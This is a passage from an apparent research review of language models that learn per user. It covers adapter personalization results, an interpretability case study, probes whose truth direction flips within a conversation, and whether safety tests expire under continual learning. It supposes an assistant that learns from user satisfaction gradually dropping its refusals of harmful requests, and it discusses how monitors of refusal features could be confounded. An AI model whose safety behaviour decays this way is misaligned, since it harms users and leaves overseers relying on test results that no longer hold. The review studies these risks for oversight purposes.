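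Kim and Kim trained rank-8 adapters on Gemma 3 4B and tested them on the last tenth of each period. The table gives the word overlap with the real abstracts.

| Training data | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
| Current period only | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.318 |
| All periods so far | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 |

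The adapters trained on a user's accumulating history at first imitated that user better than the base model did. Adding more of the user's data made them worse than the base model, at least with this training recipe.

Kim and Kim avoid this by updating the adapter on only 30% of each period's items, chosen by the score

−log(p_adapted / p_base) + log p_base

Here p_adapted and p_base are the probabilities that the current adapter and the base model give to the user's text, averaged per token on a log scale. The first term is high when the adapter has not yet made the text more probable. The second is low for text that is very improbable even under the base model, which keeps out garbled items. If the base model gives a text's tokens a typical probability of 0.3, the score is −1.20 when the adapter also gives 0.3 and −1.71 when the adapter has raised this to 0.5, so the first case gets priority.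 In effect, the score prioritizes the user's texts on which the outputs have changed least in the desired direction.

With this selection, average overlap on abstracts was 0.324, compared with 0.300 when training on all items. Training on a random 30% of items gave 0.312, so half of the improvement came from using fewer items and half from choosing them well. On reviews, the score was 0.309 with all items, 0.312 with random items and 0.313 with selected items, so the selection added almost nothing over random choice. The full system scored 0.350 on abstracts, mainly because it also retrieves old texts when it writes.

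These scores measure the generated text, so we can't use them to determine whether hidden states also moved further as the history accumulated. Wu's single adapter shows that hidden states can move further, but its seven languages differed far more than one researcher's successive papers do.

### A model tuned on one developer's code

*A Developer Inside a Code Model* (2026), a company case study from the team behind Kai, a tool for keeping code consistent, looks inside a model trained on one person's work. It uses a rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained on 20 of a developer's repositories. These contain 17 million tokens, far more text than a typical LaMP history.

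The output changed in recognisable ways. After the Rust code "pub use crate::", the base model's top prediction was "error" (probability 0.039), while the tuned model's was "config" (0.260), which usually comes next in this developer's code.

The team first compared SAE features at layer 12 and found 1,848 whose activation rates had changed. The largest changes were in features for things like Django fields (Django is a Python web framework), as if the adapter had added a set of the developer's habits. They then tried another method, which splits the weight matrices into simple components and learns which ones are needed for each token. The labels of the active components again seemed to describe the developer, such as one for Rust's visibility keywords.

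A control experiment showed that this interpretation was wrong. The team applied the same method to the base model, with the same code as input, and got the same labels, so the labels described the input text rather than what the adapter had learned. Anyone who analyses a user's model only on that user's own text could make the same mistake.

The number of active components did differ, rising from 14 to 42 at layer 12. Kai concludes that the adapter taught the model nothing new and only changed which existing circuits it uses, and how strongly. This is plausible and agrees with most of the intervention studies, but the evidence is weak. The two counts come from separate decompositions, each trained for 1,500 steps where the original method used 400,000, and two such runs might differ even on the same model. The team also says it has not yet switched components off to see whether the prediction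 changes. And the base model could not have known that this developer's projects tend to have a module called "config", so that knowledge would be new.

### Hidden states that shift within a conversation

Hidden states can also change a great deal without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) studies this in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

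They wrote yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one with both possible answers. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the answer token to tell true answers from false ones. To keep the probe from just detecting which answer the model was about to prefer, they included training examples in which a prompt had told the model to give the opposite answer to every question. They then inserted prewritten conversations before the questions and computed a margin, which is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over the questions.

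The margin stayed positive throughout for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic. After a conversation about the model's supposed consciousness, for example, the hidden states for "yes, I have subjective experiences" lay on the side the probe associates with truth. The outputs also became less accurate. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and, after a conversation in which the model claimed divine powers, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras. On general science questions, it fell only from 99% to 95%.

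Scripts from elsewhere had the same effect as conversations generated by Gemma. When the script had two models argue over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. The shift was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and did not establish that these directions cause the answers.

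These effects come from adding input while the weights stay the same, so they are not internal drift. Their sizes can't be compared with drift either, because a margin along one direction has no fixed relation to a relative drift over all directions. But the study does show that very different hidden states for the same question are not evidence that anyone changed the weights of two users' models, since the users' earlier messages may be enough to cause the difference.

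A shift caused by a conversation disappears when the user opens a new one, while a weight update remains and can affect requests on any subject. To compare the two directly, researchers could put one user's history in the prompt, train an adapter on the same history, and measure the hidden states for the same questions in each case. Liu and colleagues measured the shift caused by conversation, and Sui and colleagues already have the adapters needed to measure the shift caused by training.

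### What operators have disclosed

According to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), an essay by the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, the large commercial models do not learn while people use them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may collect feedback from many users, train a new version, test it and release it. This pooled update changes one model for everybody, at a time the company chooses. The essay describes the companies from outside and notes that they reveal little about how often they update their models.

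Per-user weights are closer to a plan than a product. Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026) proposes millions of personal models, each with a shared base, a small adapter that keeps learning, and an external memory for facts. It covers training methods, serving software and simulations with one adapter per user, and presents personal service as a long-term promise. Kai says it will not build a product on its single experiment.

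Kai's internal measurements come from a company, but they were taken on an experimental model. It is unclear whether any operator has published internal measurements from a live product that trains on its users, individually or together.

### Do safety tests expire?

Oxford AIGI argues that safety tests stop being valid once a model learns during use. At present, a government institute can test a model and publish findings that apply to the model people use, because the weights are the same. If the weights keep changing, people use later versions that nobody has tested. The effects of safety training can change too, because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on the same weights as everything else. A coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction might learn that people who object to a refusal usually have legitimate reasons, and gradually stop refusing.

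Kim and Kim's data contain a small example of a test result that would have stopped holding, though for quality and not safety. A developer who tested the adapters for abstracts after the first period would have found them better than the base model and approved them, but by the fourth period they were worse. The argument is only that someone has to check whether old results still hold, and sooner if the model changes faster.

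The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the same concern but describes several ways to limit the problem. A developer could store what the model learns as text that people can read and delete, limit how far the weights may move from the tested version, or test the changing model at regular intervals, which is likely to be expensive, according to the post. The developer could also let the model learn internally and release only snapshots that have passed a full set of tests.

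Regular testing and tested snapshots suit pooled updates, where each new version is a single model. With private adapters, a million users means a million models to test. A design like LINEUP would make this easier, since a developer could test the shared adapters once and then test a sample of their combinations. Oxford AIGI warns that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. An advantage of private adapters is that an operator can delete a user's adapter, as long as it has not been merged, but the user then loses everything the adapter had learned.

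Oxford AIGI also suggests requiring a new test whenever a model drifts too far from the tested version. This requires a measure of drift that rises with harm. The size of internal drift is a poor measure, since Wu's merged adapters drifted a long way and solved more mathematics problems. KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts has worked better, but it also rises when the model's outputs change for the better.

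The essay's more ambitious proposal is to monitor the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour, such as the features that implement refusal, and catch their decay before the answers change. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, a broadly similar monitor detected harmful models very accurately but rarely gave early warning. Lampinen and colleagues' results add another difficulty. If the meaning of a direction can reverse within one conversation while the weights stay fixed, an operator who sees a refusal feature behave differently must determine whether an update or the conversation caused it. Running the tested version on the same conversation would distinguish the two causes but would require a second pass through the model.
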